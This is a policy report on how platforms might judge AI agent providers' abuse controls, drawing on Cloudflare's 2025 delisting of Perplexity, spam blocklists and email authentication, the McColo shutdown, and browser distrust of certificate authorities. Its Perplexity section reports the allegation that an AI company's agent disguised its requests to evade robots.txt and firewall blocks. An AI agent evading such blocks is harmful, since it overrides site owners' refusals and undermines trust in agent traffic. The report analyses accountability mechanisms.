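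A platform could also test a provider's controls directly. It could open ordinary accounts with several providers, tell each provider's agent to create fifty false accounts on a site the platform owns, and record whether the model refuses, whether monitoring interrupts the task, and whether the provider bans the user. The platform would need the providers' consent, since most would otherwise treat the test as a breach of their terms. Because every provider would get the same task, the results would not depend on which criminals each one attracts. Cloudflare ran a similar test on Perplexity in 2025, although it was looking for misconduct by the company, not by its users.

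### The removal of Perplexity from Cloudflare's list

Cloudflare keeps a list of verified bots, which are automated visitors whose operators it has vetted. In 2025, its filters let these bots through by default. On 4 August that year, it removed Perplexity from the list, and it set out its evidence in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025).

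Some of Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity was still getting their content after they had barred it in robots.txt and blocked its two declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, with firewall rules. Cloudflare confirmed that the rules were blocking both bots on the pages in question. It then bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, and did not make them discoverable anywhere. It gave each one a robots.txt file that barred all automated visitors and added firewall rules against Perplexity's bots. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about these domains, the answers described their content in detail. The test rules out the obvious innocent explanation, that Perplexity had found the material in a search index or on another site.

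Cloudflare's traffic records suggested that Perplexity got around blocks by disguising its requests. When a site blocked the declared bot, requests arrived under the name of Chrome on a Mac, from addresses outside Perplexity's published list. The addresses and networks changed in response to further blocks. Cloudflare estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared bots. On those figures, between 11 and 23 per cent of Perplexity's requests were undeclared, and a site that tracked only requests under Perplexity's name would have missed them.

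Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's bot read the robots.txt file and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the ban and showed a block page instead, the bot stopped again, and no other visitor came in its place.

Perplexity denied the charge. A spokesman told TechCrunch that Cloudflare's post was a "sales pitch", that its screenshots showed no access to any content, and that the bot "isn't even ours", according to CyberScoop's *AI company Perplexity is sneaking to get around blocks on crawlers*. In a fuller explanation later, Perplexity said Cloudflare had mistaken unrelated traffic from Browserbase, a remote-browser host, for its own, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. Perplexity said it used Browserbase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If so, Cloudflare had overstated the disguised traffic by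 a factor of at least 65. Perplexity also suggested that Cloudflare might simply have wanted publicity, and noted that it was a Cloudflare customer itself, according to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*.

The misattribution argument is plausible for the volume of traffic. Many companies' agents share Browserbase's browsers, and a visitor that looks like Chrome on a Mac could belong to any of them. Cloudflare said it had identified the crawler by combining machine learning with network signals, but it did not publish enough for an outsider to check the count. The argument is much weaker for the test on the new domains, where Cloudflare itself asked Perplexity the questions. If a hired browser made those visits, it did so for Perplexity, after the site had refused access to Perplexity's own bots.

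Perplexity's other defence was that its assistant is not a crawler, because it fetches a page only when a user asks for it. It argued that treating such tools as malicious bots would "criminalize email clients and web browsers" (quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Delists And Blocks Perplexity From Crawling Websites*). This is a serious argument about robots.txt, which was designed for crawlers, and the same dispute has now arisen over blocks on shopping agents. But it does not explain why a visitor would return under another name just after a firewall had refused it.

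Cloudflare had an interest in the outcome too. It sells protection against bots, and a month earlier it had launched a marketplace in which sites charge AI companies for crawling. It represented the complainants, investigated their complaints and decided the outcome, with no outside body to hear an appeal.

Along with the removal, Cloudflare added the disguised crawler's characteristics to a rule that blocks AI crawlers. All its customers can use the rule, including those on free plans. Before the end of August, Cloudflare also accepted Browserbase as one of its first signed agents. Browserbase's *Stealth just got a huge upgrade* (2025) said some customers could now bypass Cloudflare "in an official capacity" and advertised better coverage of "the hardest bot defenses". Elsewhere, Browserbase said its signature would "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents, but the signing standard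 disclaims any such assurance.

More than a year later, Cloudflare still cites the Perplexity case as its precedent. Its public list of AI crawlers, *Bot reference*, includes both of Perplexity's declared bots but does not show whether either has regained verified status.

### What Cloudflare now requires

Cloudflare has since rewritten the programme. Its current policy, *Verified bots*, sets two conditions. First, a bot must identify itself honestly, through a cryptographic signature, a published list of addresses with a stable name, or a look-up that ties its address to the operator's domain. Second, it must not be abusive, which means that it obeys robots.txt, keeps its request rate reasonable, and has not been caught evading site owners' wishes or attacking sites.

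Verified status is worth less now that site owners decide which kinds of verified bot to admit, but losing it still hurts providers. Lee and Becker noted in *Your site, your rules* (July 2026) that Cloudflare stands in front of more than 20 per cent of web domains, and they called the loss of trusted status there "a deterrent with teeth". Cloudflare has since added a clause that lets it revoke the status of all an organisation's bots if the organisation breaks the rules repeatedly, or follows them with one bot while breaking them with another. The clause covers what Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing, and is a fairly clear example of trust set at the provider level.

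The conditions barely cover misuse by an agent's users. Since 1 July 2026 Cloudflare has labelled each verified bot as either Direct, if only its operator can send requests with it, or Intermediary, if many outside users can. It warns site owners that they may trust an intermediary's operator without trusting "every end user driving it", but it doesn't require operators to check those users, investigate complaints about them or ban them. A shopping agent could sign every request, obey robots.txt and keep its traffic low while its users tried one stolen card after another. Cloudflare might still act if the users attacked a site, or if the traffic no longer matched the purpose the operator had declared. Those provisions would catch an operator whose service had become a tool for fraud, but probably not one that was merely careless.

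Cloudflare is experimenting with an extra line in each request that would name the party behind an intermediary, such as OpenAI in Lee and Becker's example. This would help a site hold the right company responsible when a request passes through several parties. Lee and Becker concede that such trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), published on 16 October, introduced a system that keeps checking verified bots after approval. It records whether each bot honours robots.txt and whether it slows down when a site answers with code 429, which means "too many requests". The results place the bot in a trust band, or score range, that can change with its behaviour. According to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, Cloudflare plans to publish the bands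 and later let customers choose the band below which they treat a bot's traffic differently, but it has set no date. The bands reflect repeated behaviour, so a single bad request would not be enough to lower a bot's band.

Cloudflare can score these two habits because it sees both the site's instruction and the bot's response through its filters. Card fraud is harder to score because the filters don't show the disputes that reveal it. To build a comparable band for fraud, Cloudflare would need shops to trust it enough to share their confirmed fraud cases and order totals.

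## How did email receivers deal with networks that let spam out?

Email receivers have judged other companies' abuse controls since the 1990s. Like platforms, they cannot see those controls directly, so they rely on the messages they receive, the sending addresses and their own records of earlier mail. They first used this evidence to refuse mail from individual machines. Later they also put pressure on the companies that ran those machines or connected them to the internet.

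### Address blocklists

An address blocklist is a published list of network addresses that its maintainers consider sources of spam. *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure* (Tang, Linden and colleagues, 2013) describes how two of them worked. The Composite Blocking List collected mail from very large mail servers and from spam traps, which are mailboxes set up to catch spam, and listed addresses that behaved like infected computers. The Passive Spam Block List let anyone remove their own provider's mail server, which reduced the number of innocent machines listed. Every list has biases because its maintainers decide where to put the traps and what counts as spam.

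When a machine at 203.0.113.25 tries to deliver a message, the receiving server reverses the four numbers, adds the name of the blocklist, and looks up the result, 25.113.0.203.list.example, in the internet's ordinary directory of names. If the address is on the list, the lookup returns a dummy address such as 127.0.0.2, whose last number can indicate the reason for the listing. If it isn't, the lookup finds no such name. This takes a fraction of a second, and the server can close the connection before receiving any of the message.

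Simple checks like this can remove much of the spam before software has to scan the messages. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, studied a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. In October and early November 2008, blocklists and other simple rules removed between 32 and 56 per cent of its spam at this stage, depending on the day.

But an address is a poor way to identify the company responsible for spam. Most spam comes from infected computers whose owners don't know about it, so when one address is blocklisted, the spammer can switch to another infected computer. Many honest senders also share an address with strangers.

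### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Receivers needed to tie each sender's record to a more stable name, and they chose the domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign. Three standards let a receiver check that a message comes from the domain it names.

With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of shop.example publishes the addresses of the machines that may send its mail, and the receiver checks whether the connecting machine is among them. But SPF checks the return address used for delivery, which the recipient normally never sees. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sender signs each message and the receiver checks the signature against a public key that the signing domain publishes, as with signed agent requests. A spammer can still sign with his own domain and write shop.example in the "From" line.

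DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes that gap by requiring the domain in the "From" line to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes an instruction to do nothing about mail that fails, quarantine it or reject it. The owner can receive reports about who is sending mail in the domain's name.

Like a signed request, a message that passes all three checks may still come from a spammer, but the receiver can now keep a record of the sender under a stable name. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines*, Gmail tracks volume and complaints for each domain as well as for each network address. If one domain uses up its allowance, others on the same machine may therefore be unaffected.

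The guidelines also make a new domain less useful to a spammer. They tell senders to start with a low volume and raise it slowly, and they warn that suddenly doubling it can lead to limits or a worse reputation. A spammer who abandons a bad domain can replace it cheaply but needs time to build up the new one.

### What Google, Yahoo and Microsoft require

In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began enforcing minimum standards for bulk senders, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. The details below come from Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Yahoo's *FAQs* and Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*. Yahoo's complaint limit comes from Zacholska-Majer (2025), in *Yahoo Sender Hub “Insights”*.

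| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a bulk sender | A domain that sends about 5,000 messages in 24 hours to personal Gmail accounts, even once | A sender of "significant" volume, with no figure given | A domain that sends 5,000 or more messages to Microsoft's consumer services |
| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Complaint limit | Below 0.1 per cent, and never 0.3 per cent | 0.3 per cent | No figure in these rules |
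| If authentication fails | Temporary or permanent rejection, or the spam folder | The spam folder or rejection | The junk folder or rejection |
| If complaints are too high | More mail goes to spam, and Google will not help with delivery problems | Yahoo may delay, divert or reject mail | No stated consequence in these rules |

Google penalises senders based on their complaint rate, the share of messages that recipients report as spam. Above 0.1 per cent, fewer of a sender's messages reach the inbox. Above 0.3 per cent, even fewer do, and the sender can't ask Google to intervene until the rate has stayed below 0.3 per cent for seven consecutive days. For a shop that sends 100,000 newsletters, these thresholds are 100 and 300 complaints.

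Senders that fail authentication face blunter penalties, which Google began to apply more strictly in November 2025. The receiving server may refuse the message and return a code that identifies the missing requirement. Microsoft's support page describes rejection, but its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* describes the junk folder first and rejection if the problem continues. BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported outright rejection from the first day.

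These rules also apply to companies that send mail for others. Google tells email service providers that they are responsible for their clients' sending practices, and that they should publish an address for abuse reports and immediately remove any client who sends spam. When a user marks a message as spam, Yahoo's Complaint Feedback Loop sends a copy with full technical headers to the company that enrolled the signing domain, so that the company can work out which customer sent it.

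### From one bad customer to the whole network

A provider that ignores complaints can defeat a narrow block. Suppose a hosting company has 1,024 addresses and rents four of them to a spammer. A blocklist operator lists those four, and the company moves the spammer to four others. The operator can keep listing the new addresses, or it can list all 1,024. If it lists them all, mail from the company's other customers bounces, and they complain to the company or leave. The company then profits from keeping the spammer only if the spammer pays more rent than the company loses from customers who leave.

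Administrators of Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups that predates the web, had already used the same tactic. Each Usenet server passed its users' posts on to other servers, and nobody was in charge of the whole system. When a provider let its customers flood the groups with spam, administrators could agree to discard every post from that provider, including posts by honest users. They called this the Usenet Death Penalty and usually announced it some days in advance. In August 1997 they imposed it on UUNET, then one of the largest internet providers, and lifted it within about a week, after UUNET had acted against its spammers. They also briefly imposed it on CompuServe that November. In January 2000 the threat of the penalty was enough to make the cable internet provider Excite@Home act.

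The cases are encouraging, but there were few of them, and they come from a small community whose administrators could easily see whether the spam had stopped. The targets were also large companies with reputations to protect and mostly honest customers.

Email blocklists adopted the tactic in the early 2000s. SPEWS, which was run anonymously, openly widened its listings when a provider kept a spammer as a customer. UCEPROTECT has had a level that lists a provider's entire network. The large mailbox companies are less strict. Yahoo counts the reputation of the whole network, identified by its autonomous system number (its ID on the internet), as one factor among several. It says it does not usually send mail to the spam folder for poor reputation alone.

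### The disconnection of McColo

The most drastic measure is to disconnect the provider, as happened to McColo, a Californian hosting company. Its customers included sellers of fake medicines, distributors of child abuse images and the operators of several botnets, which are collections of infected computers that criminals control remotely. McColo housed the machines that sent the botnets their instructions, but the spam came from infected computers around the world, so blocking mail from McColo's own addresses would have stopped very little of it.

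Complaints about McColo had achieved almost nothing. Spamhaus, which publishes several widely used blocklists, wrote that it and others had warned about the company for several years. Ferguson, one of ten researchers who published a dossier on McColo, told Computerworld (*Hosting firm shutdown forces botnets to relocate*) that his group had spent two years going through legitimate channels. He said that when McColo replied at all, it "just played a shell game", perhaps changing the address of one site.

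The Washington Post then showed its own findings to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both cut it off on 11 November 2008, and six major botnets lost contact with their controllers. Two days later, according to the security company IronPort, spam volume was about 58 per cent lower than at the start of the week.

Clayton confirmed the fall in spam at the British provider. Much of what McColo's customers had sent was evidently crude and easy to filter. Before the disconnection, one of the provider's simplest rules threw out as many as 900,000 messages a day because they were addressed to people who did not exist. Afterwards it threw out about 50,000. The number of messages stopped by a blocklist also fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole.

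The filtering company Cloudmark similarly argued that the closure had done little. It told The Register (2008) that the number of connections had dropped but the volume of spam had not changed much, because the senders responsible for most of the spam at large internet providers were unaffected. This may well have been true of Cloudmark's biggest customers, but at Clayton's provider, where Cloudmark's software was the last stage of filtering, the spam that reached that stage also fell sharply.

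The fall in spam did not last everywhere. In *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009) tracked mail at several sites in Japan and the United States. A company in Tokyo received 20.1 million spam messages in April 2008 and 10.9 million in January 2009, and the volume was still well below its old level in May 2009. At a small research network, spam had almost returned to its former level by April 2009. The Srizbi botnet's share of the Tokyo company's spam fell from between 30 and 45 per cent before the disconnection to 2 per cent by March 2009, but other infected Windows computers sent nearly all the rest. Mori and colleagues suspect that spammers had switched to other botnets.

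Clayton and Mori each measured the amount of spam, so their results don't show whether other hosting companies became stricter. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown*, which examined a security vendor's reputation data, also reports mixed results. Spam fell in 87 per cent of the regions that sent it, but the number of addresses identified as spam sources kept growing.

### Publishing who sends the spam

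Researchers including Andrew Whinston of the University of Texas and John Quarterman, a specialist in internet measurement, tested whether organisations reduce the spam leaving their networks when others can see how much there is. In May 2011 they launched SpamRankings.net, which each month named the ten networks that sent the most spam in each country it covered. Tang and colleagues compared the four countries on the site (the United States, Canada, Belgium and Turkey) with four they tracked privately (Indonesia, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Iran). The study covered 1,718 networks up to January 2012.

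The researchers estimated that publishing the list reduced a network's outgoing spam by about 16 per cent. One hospital security chief told them that he traced thousands of messages to a single user after his medical centre topped the list. He said the spam stopped as soon as she changed her password.

The design is weak, however. The researchers chose the countries where they expected publicity, and before the experiment those countries' networks sent about half as much spam on average as the comparison networks. Spam was falling everywhere, by an average of 55 per cent in the published countries and 46 per cent in the others, and the largest drop, 71 per cent, was in the Netherlands, where the researchers published nothing. The estimate also depends heavily on the statistical model. When Tang and colleagues analysed spam on a logarithmic scale, their result implied a fall of about 94 per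 cent, which is hard to believe.

Tang and Whinston (2020), in *Do Reputational Sanctions Deter Negligence in Information Security Management?*, found that organisations named on the site cut their spam more than unnamed ones in the same countries. The effect was stronger for large organisations and for those that carry other networks' traffic. This suggests that publicity works on companies with customers to lose, but the results share the weaknesses of the country comparison.

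A later experiment is much more convincing because the researchers assigned organisations at random. *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) covered 7,919 American organisations, grouped in threes by industry and size. One organisation in each group received no report. Another received a private report with its spam volume, some of the offending addresses and its rank among its peers. The third received a similar report and learned that anyone could look up its results on a public website.

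According to Brooks in *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, an account published by the university, the private reports had no effect over the next six months. Among the organisations with public reports, the 25% that had sent the most spam cut it by a third, while the amount from smaller senders did not change.

The result for the private reports is more surprising. The researchers took their spam data from a blocklist that receivers already used, and the organisations now also had some of the addresses to investigate, but they still did nothing measurable. A likely reason is that an office loses nothing when receivers refuse spam from its infected computers. Blocking hurts when it affects mail that the organisation wants to send. Tang and colleagues describe the resulting queues on the mail server, delayed or lost messages, and calls from unhappy users.

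Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, in *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, repeated the experiment with 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. In 2017 they sent half of the firms three emails, two months apart, with a link to a public site. On one of two measures, spam from the emailed firms fell by roughly 13 per cent relative to the other half, and by about 35 per cent among firms that had already been sending spam. The other measure showed no significant change across the full sample. The effect had faded by the third email, and fewer than half of the emailed firms opened the messages.

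They also counted phishing sites, the fake websites that criminals use to steal passwords, on each firm's network. Internet providers and web hosts did not reduce them, but the journal version, *Understanding Security Vulnerability Awareness, Firm Incentives, and ICT Development in Pan-Asia* (2020), reports a statistically significant reduction among firms outside the hosting business. The comparison is fragile because few firms had any phishing sites, but Zhuang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. An ordinary firm with a phishing site on its server has been hacked and wants the site gone, while the person behind a phishing site on a host's server may be a paying customer. A fraudster may likewise be a paying customer of an AI company.

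These experiments tested publicity, and none of them varied how much mail receivers refused. They suggest that private complaints have little effect and that public comparison gets some of the worst offenders to improve. The argument that a wide block influences a provider more rests on the Usenet episodes and the economic reasoning above.

### Innocent neighbours and small mail servers

Wide listings deliberately harm honest customers so that their complaints will put pressure on the provider. List-keepers defend this by saying that they widen a listing only after the provider has ignored narrower ones, and that honest customers can move elsewhere. This defence is reasonable when the customer is a business that rents a server by the month, but much weaker when the customer does not know why their mail is bouncing, has a long contract, or has only one local provider.

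Critics also object that nobody elected the list-keepers. SPEWS was the extreme case because its keepers were anonymous, so a listed company could not appeal to them directly. UCEPROTECT has charged for quick removal, which gives a list-keeper a financial interest in listing people. The usual reply, which Spamhaus has long given, is that a blocklist is only an opinion and each receiver decides whether to use it, so a list with too many mistakes should lose its users. This competition does restrain careless lists, but it does little for a sender on a list that most large receivers trust, and some blocked senders have gone to court instead.

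The large mailbox companies now hold much of this power, and their rules are hardest on people who run their own mail servers. Spamhaus's Policy Blocklist covers ranges of addresses, such as home connections, that should not deliver mail directly, regardless of their record. Microsoft warns that it may not accept connections from addresses that a provider reassigns among its customers. A hobbyist who avoids this by renting a server may inherit the reputation of neighbouring customers. Google states that the activity of any sender on a shared address affects all of them, and that when the address reaches its quota, every domain on it must stop sending.

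Small senders also have a harder time getting help. Google's FAQ tells bulk senders that meet every requirement how to ask for help with delivery problems, but gives small senders no equivalent route. Yahoo accepts requests from new senders and may adjust their reputation after a review. Neither company will put a sender on a list of guaranteed exceptions. Receivers also make mistakes. In March 2026, Microsoft warned senders of a problem that could cause it to temporarily reject mail from some addresses at higher rates.

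Forwarding can make legitimate email fail SPF, because the message arrives from a machine that the original sender never authorised. In a comment under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, a customer described buying event tickets with a personal address, over 20 years old, that forwarded to Outlook.com. The email needed to verify the account never came, and the customer was sure that Outlook had bounced it. One comment cannot establish the cause, but the risk is well known enough that Google exempts forwarded messages and mailing lists from the requirement that the "From" domain match.

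## What happens when browsers stop trusting a certificate authority?

Certificate authorities confirm to a browser that it has reached the website it asked for. Browser makers keep lists of the authorities they trust, and an authority must apply to join. They judge far fewer companies than email receivers do. An authority removed from the major lists has little left to sell to websites, and several have left the business soon afterwards.

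### What an authority vouches for

When a browser connects to shop.example, the shop's server sends it a certificate, a small file, digitally signed by a certificate authority, which states that a particular public key belongs to shop.example. The browser checks the signature and makes the server prove that it holds the matching private key. Without these checks, someone who controlled a café's wireless network could pose as the shop and collect card numbers. A valid certificate does not show that the shop is honest, just as a signed request does not show that an AI agent is honest.

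Certificate authorities seldom sign website certificates with their root key, their most important key. They use it to approve intermediate keys, which then sign the certificates. Browsers hold a list of roots and accept any certificate that leads back to one of them.

With few exceptions, a certificate authority that browsers trust can issue a certificate for any website. Even if a bank buys its certificate from a careful authority, a criminal who gets one in the bank's name from a careless authority can impersonate the bank. The bank is not the careless authority's customer, so it cannot protect itself by switching to another one and must rely on browser makers to stop trusting that authority.

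### How browser makers run their lists

Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft keep the most important lists of trusted authorities. Each sets its own entry rules, and Mozilla's include audits, according to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024). Authorities must also follow the Baseline Requirements, which they and the browser makers write together in an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum. Browser makers can later remove an authority they have admitted. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes a policy under which an authority keeps its place only if its value to Chrome users exceeds the risk of keeping it.

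An authority that breaks a rule has to publish a report on what went wrong and what it will change. Mozilla keeps a public file on each incident, where anyone can question the authority. In October 2026, the keys of an Indian authority, eMudhra, turned out to be worthless, and Mozilla's file on the incident had 124 followers within about three weeks.

Public logs provide evidence that the authority does not control. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities send the certificates they issue to several logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Browsers reject a certificate that lacks these timestamps. They require timestamps from different logs so that an authority cannot hide a certificate with the help of one dishonest log, as *SoK* (2023), a review of such systems, explains. A domain's owner can search the logs for every certificate issued in its name, although the logs cannot prevent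 a bad certificate from being issued.

### DigiNotar: removal within days

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, reported the findings of his security company, Fox-IT, which DigiNotar had called in. An intruder was active on the network from 17 June to 22 July 2011. On 19 July a routine check found 128 fraudulent certificates. DigiNotar revoked them, and about 200 more by the end of the month. It did not tell Mozilla, although some of the certificates were for a Mozilla site.

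DigiNotar missed a certificate for Google's domain that the intruder had created on 10 July. From 4 to 29 August, someone used it to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99 per cent of them in Iran. The interception ended after an Iranian user posted in a Google forum about a Chrome warning that something was wrong with the certificate. Fox-IT counted 531 fraudulent certificates. All of DigiNotar's certificate servers had belonged to one Windows domain, and a single weak password gave access to all of them. An outside firm had regularly tested and audited DigiNotar's security.

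Mozilla and Microsoft stopped trusting DigiNotar within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons: DigiNotar had failed to notify Mozilla, nobody knew how many fraudulent certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. It contrasted DigiNotar with Comodo, an authority that had contained a similar attack that spring and reported it at once. In Comodo's case, Mozilla had blocked only the fraudulent certificates. Prins found the same boast in an intruder's script at DigiNotar as in the Comodo attack, so the same people may well have attacked both. The Comodo break-in was also much smaller, so it is hard to say how much Comodo's openness affected Mozilla's response.

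When Mozilla stopped trusting DigiNotar, it did almost nothing to spare existing customers. Firefox warned visitors away from sites that used DigiNotar certificates, though they could click past the warning if the certificate dated from before July 2011. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the government's own certificates. Days later, the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurance that those certificates were safe, and Mozilla ended the exemption. DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO, then closed it down.

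### Symantec: removal in stages

Symantec held roughly 30 per cent of the market, according to terms.law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017), so browsers could not stop trusting it with only a week's notice. In 2015 it admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domains' owners, which included Google. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more questionable certificates using the public logs and "a few minutes of work". Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016.

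In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, used the logs to find more test certificates that Symantec should never have issued. They came from CrossCert, one of four outside partners that checked applicants for Symantec. Google alleged that Symantec had issued 30,000 certificates improperly, while Symantec maintained that only 127 were suspicious. The figures differ because Google's covers certificates that had passed through partners whose checks nobody could now rely on. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* file attributes more than 10,000 of these to CrossCert and more than 20,000 to the other partners. The logs recorded which certificates existed, but not how carefully anyone had checked the applicants. Mozilla also questioned why the auditors had given clean opinions without mentioning the partner programme.

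Google proposed to start rejecting Symantec's certificates in August 2017, and Mozilla proposed to start later that year. After months of public argument they settled on a slower plan, which Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out in September. Chrome would first reject certificates that Symantec's old system issued after 1 December 2017. In April 2018 it would reject those issued before June 2016, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes as the riskiest. It would reject the rest in October 2018. Companies could postpone the change on their own machines until January 2019.

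Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a 30 per cent stake. DigiCert said it had replaced more than 5 million certificates free of charge, in a statement published in Vigilance Security Magazine (*DigiCert works with its customers and partners*). A month before the final date, and a year after the announcement, Rowley (2018), of DigiCert, estimated that 1 to 2 per cent of the million most popular domains, or 10,000 to 20,000 sites, had still not switched.

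### Entrust: removal for a pattern

In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates. It cited six years of compliance failures, promises of improvement that Entrust had not kept, and a lack of "tangible, measurable progress". Nobody had broken into Entrust, and Google did not accuse it of any single disaster. Many of the individual faults were small. In one dispute that spring, thousands of certificates lacked a web link that the rules required. The omission probably endangered no one, but the rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates, and it was slow to do so. When an authority argues publicly about small rules, browser makers get some indication of how it will handle a serious fault that the public can't see.

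Chrome rejected certificates whose earliest log timestamp fell after the deadline and accepted older ones until they expired. Google moved the deadline from 31 October 2024 to 11 November to match a Chrome release. In the comments on Mozilla's 2011 DigiNotar post, one volunteer had suggested blocking certificates by date, and another had asked whether an authority could forge the dates. In 2016, Mozilla caught the Chinese authority WoSign backdating certificates to get around a deadline. A log's timestamp is much harder to fake because the authority doesn't write it.

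At the time, a certificate could last up to 398 days, so the last of Entrust's would have expired in December 2025. Website owners only had to buy their next one elsewhere. Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, in early 2025.

### The removals of 2025 and 2026

Google used the same method on Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. It announced the decision on 30 May 2025 and set a cut-off of 31 July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives almost the same reasons as for Entrust.

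eMudhra required something faster. It had won browser makers' trust in 2018, partly on the strength of its work for India's digital government programme, according to MK, in *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system*. On 17 October 2026 a researcher called Wayne told browser makers that he had obtained the private keys of eight eMudhra intermediates. As proof, he used each key to sign the message "We have a problem here", which *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) publishes for anyone to check. eMudhra had generated the keys with almost no randomness, so anyone could work them out and impersonate any website. Jackson, in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, wrote that Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that.

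On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the website-certificate business, but Chrome still trusted another eMudhra root. Google and others asked how eMudhra had handled its remaining keys, and its answers did not convince them. Google therefore set a cut-off of 16 November for that root as well, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*. Nobody had shown that those keys were weak, but the burden of proof was on eMudhra, even though it was already leaving the business. In its own report, eMudhra admitted only that the keys had passed through the memory of an ordinary computer, outside the secure hardware that should have held them, and that it could not show it had followed its own rules.

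Browser makers also withdraw trust for reasons unrelated to an authority's conduct. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026) announced that Chrome would reject all authority keys of a common type called P-256 from 15 March 2027, as part of a faster move to stronger cryptography.

### Why authorities take the threat seriously

A single browser maker can hurt a certificate authority by distrusting it, because no shop will pay for a certificate that makes Chrome show its customers a full-page warning. Blocking by email receivers hurts only when many of them do it. *SoK* notes that only browser makers can act when a log exposes a bad authority, and that this concentrates power in them. That concentration also makes their threat to distrust an authority credible.

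Public evidence also helps. Sleevi's few minutes with the logs and Wayne's signed message made it hard for Symantec and eMudhra to deny the facts. But someone still has to look at the evidence. eMudhra's certificates were public for about 18 months before anyone noticed the flaw, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*.

A website can get a certificate from another authority within minutes, often for free, and its visitors will not notice the change. A browser maker can therefore stop trusting an authority without doing its customers serious harm, if it gives them time to switch. Someone whose AI agent holds months of instructions and account connections would find it harder to switch providers.

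### Whether other authorities became more careful

Browser makers cannot remove authorities at random, so there is no equivalent of the randomised spam experiments. The most useful study, *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2018), used software to check browser-trusted certificates against the rules. It found that errors had fallen steeply since 2012, and that only 0.02 per cent of certificates in 2017 had any. But a few large authorities accounted for most of the improvement, and many small ones kept making mistakes. Fear of removal may explain part of the change. Automation probably explains much of it, since Let's Encrypt, a free authority that opened in 2015, issues huge numbers of certificates using software that formats them correctly each time.

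Later cases suggest that removing one authority does not deter all the others. Google based its case against Chunghwa and Netlock on conduct in the year after it announced Entrust's removal. eMudhra created its weak keys on 30 April 2025, ten months after that announcement. But these cases include only failures, and an authority that hired more compliance staff in 2024 would not appear in incident reports. The clearer effect of removal is that the authority at fault loses its certificate business. DigiNotar closed, Symantec and Entrust sold their certificate businesses, and eMudhra withdrew.

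The threat of removal may also encourage authorities to hide mistakes. One commenter on Mozilla's DigiNotar post defended the lenient treatment of Comodo by arguing that if an authority were removed over a mistake it had handled well, the others would learn never to admit one. The worry is real, because Google drew on incident reports that Entrust had been required to publish when it decided to stop trusting Entrust's new certificates. Public certificate logs make it hard to hide a bad certificate, but not a break-in or a careless key ceremony. A platform that lowered its rating of AI providers for announcing bans would likewise encourage them to stop announcing bans.

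### Objections to the browser makers' power

Another commenter on the DigiNotar post, Ken Dawber, complained that Mozilla had acted as "judge, jury and executioner" and wanted an outside body to decide. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. That was a fair answer from Mozilla, but it would be weaker from Google, because Chrome has well over half of the browser market and Google runs its own certificate authority and so judges its competitors.

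Publicity is a partial check on this, but no independent body hears appeals. Mozilla's file on Symantec lists each allegation with Symantec's answer and Mozilla's conclusion. Mozilla dismissed one of Symantec's explanations as a weak excuse, accepted that another fault was an oversight, and struck out one allegation. Symantec's replies and the public debate also changed the timetable.

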